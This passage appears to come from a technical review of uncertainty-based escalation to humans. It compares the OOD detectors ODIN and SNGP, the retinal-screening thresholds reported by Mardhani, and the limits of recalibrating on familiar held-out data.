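| SNGP | LSUN scenes | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | SVHN house numbers | 0.991 | 5.0% | 0.8% |

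With the 5% threshold, ODIN missed half the house numbers despite an AUROC of 0.90. The tuned threshold caught more of them, but it also escalated 20% of familiar images. SNGP did much better than ODIN on house numbers but worse on Tiny ImageNet, so which detector is better depends on the kind of unfamiliar image.

Many papers report FPR95, a result at a single threshold, but not all define it the same way. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, defines it as the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the detector correctly accepts 95% of familiar ones. As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn, other papers reverse the two classes, so FPR95 becomes the share of familiar inputs escalated when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. A user comparing published results has to check which definition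 each paper uses.

### Threshold results in medicine

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) reports the counts that a safety user needs, but for methods that don't run chains. The task was to find patients whose diabetic eye disease calls for a specialist. Mardhani froze RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, and trained only a small final part. The table covers 1,878 photographs from the DDR dataset, 844 of which showed disease that needed referral. Mardhani trained the variational layer on DDR and the SNGP-style layer on another dataset, APTOS.

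| Final layer | Score used to call a human | Photographs sent to a human | Diseased cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | None | 0% | 129 | 307 |
| Variational | Entropy | 20% | 72 | 194 |
| Variational | Mutual information | 20% | 83 | 223 |
| SNGP-style | None | 0% | 616 | 137 |
| SNGP-style | Entropy | 20% | 519 | 59 |

Sending the most uncertain fifth of X-rays to a human removed 57 of the variational layer's 129 missed cases when ranked by entropy, and 46 when ranked by mutual information. Entropy, which measures total uncertainty, was therefore more useful here than mutual information, which measures only the spread of predictions across posterior samples. Mutual information was the better score in the Llama 3 experiment, where the task was to recognize unfamiliar text, but in screening a human also needs to see X-rays that are familiar but ambiguous.

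On APTOS, the SNGP-style layer missed only 3 diseased cases, and none after referring 73 of the 366 photographs to a human. On DDR, it missed hundreds after referring the same share. A hospital relying on the APTOS result would have had no warning of this. Layers trained on DDR did far better with the same fixed features, so the pretrained network can't fully explain the misses.

How clinicians would use such an alarm is a separate question. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reviewed 53 papers on signals such as heart and brain recordings in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*. They found the available methods promising but called for research on how people in a clinic would respond to uncertainty estimates.

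In *Reliable uncertainty estimates in deep learning with efficient Metropolis-Hastings algorithms*, Schmal and Mäder (2026) cite medicine and autonomous driving as motivation. They run SGHMC chains with added acceptance tests, but they compare samplers by accuracy and calibration on handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. Their minibatch acceptance test hardly changed either measure. On CIFAR-10, accuracy went from 86.9% to 86.8% and calibration error from 1.7% to 1.5%. These figures don't show how many dangerous cases an alarm would miss.

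*Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) does use a fixed-threshold measure for an ensemble built with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves and reweights a population of networks. But it tests on ordinary photographs and uses an energy score computed from the network's outputs rather than the spread. It also sets the threshold using validation images from the unfamiliar datasets, an advantage that a deployed system wouldn't have.

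### Recalibrating on held-out data

Recalibration can correct a uniform error. In the numerical example, halving the threshold restores the original error rates, and a user can find the new threshold from familiar data alone.

The same procedure fails when the spreads are too small only for unfamiliar inputs, as happens when a short chain's spread saturates in wide directions. The system then misses 60% of unfamiliar inputs, but the problem doesn't show up in the held-out data because the system still escalates 5% of familiar ones.

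More generally, let $r(x)$ be the ratio of the chain's spread to the exact posterior's spread at input $x$. Resetting the threshold on familiar data corrects for the typical value of $r$ on those inputs. The correction works for a new kind of input only if $r$ is about the same there. We can't confirm this from familiar data, because two chains can have the same $r$ on every familiar input and very different values elsewhere.

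Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's outputs by a constant fitted on held-out data, has the same limit. On APTOS, it lowered the calibration error of Mardhani's ordinary classifier from 0.035 to 0.019, but the numbers of missed cases and false alarms stayed at 17 and 27 because rescaling can lower a probability of 0.9 but can't move it across the decision threshold of 0.5.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, with a formal guarantee that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses held-out data to decide how large the set must be. De Jong and colleagues explain that this calibration data should have the same distribution as the test data, which is not the case when the model receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

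Adding unfamiliar examples to the held-out data helps if future inputs resemble them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on either familiar data or a separate set of unfamiliar data, then using the same threshold for every test set. In their results, performance still varied: the ODIN threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 missed 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet but 17% of house numbers. A user can repeat such a test with several kinds of unfamiliar input, leaving each one out of the tuning in turn, and report the worst miss rate, though the rate could be higher for kinds of input that weren't tested.
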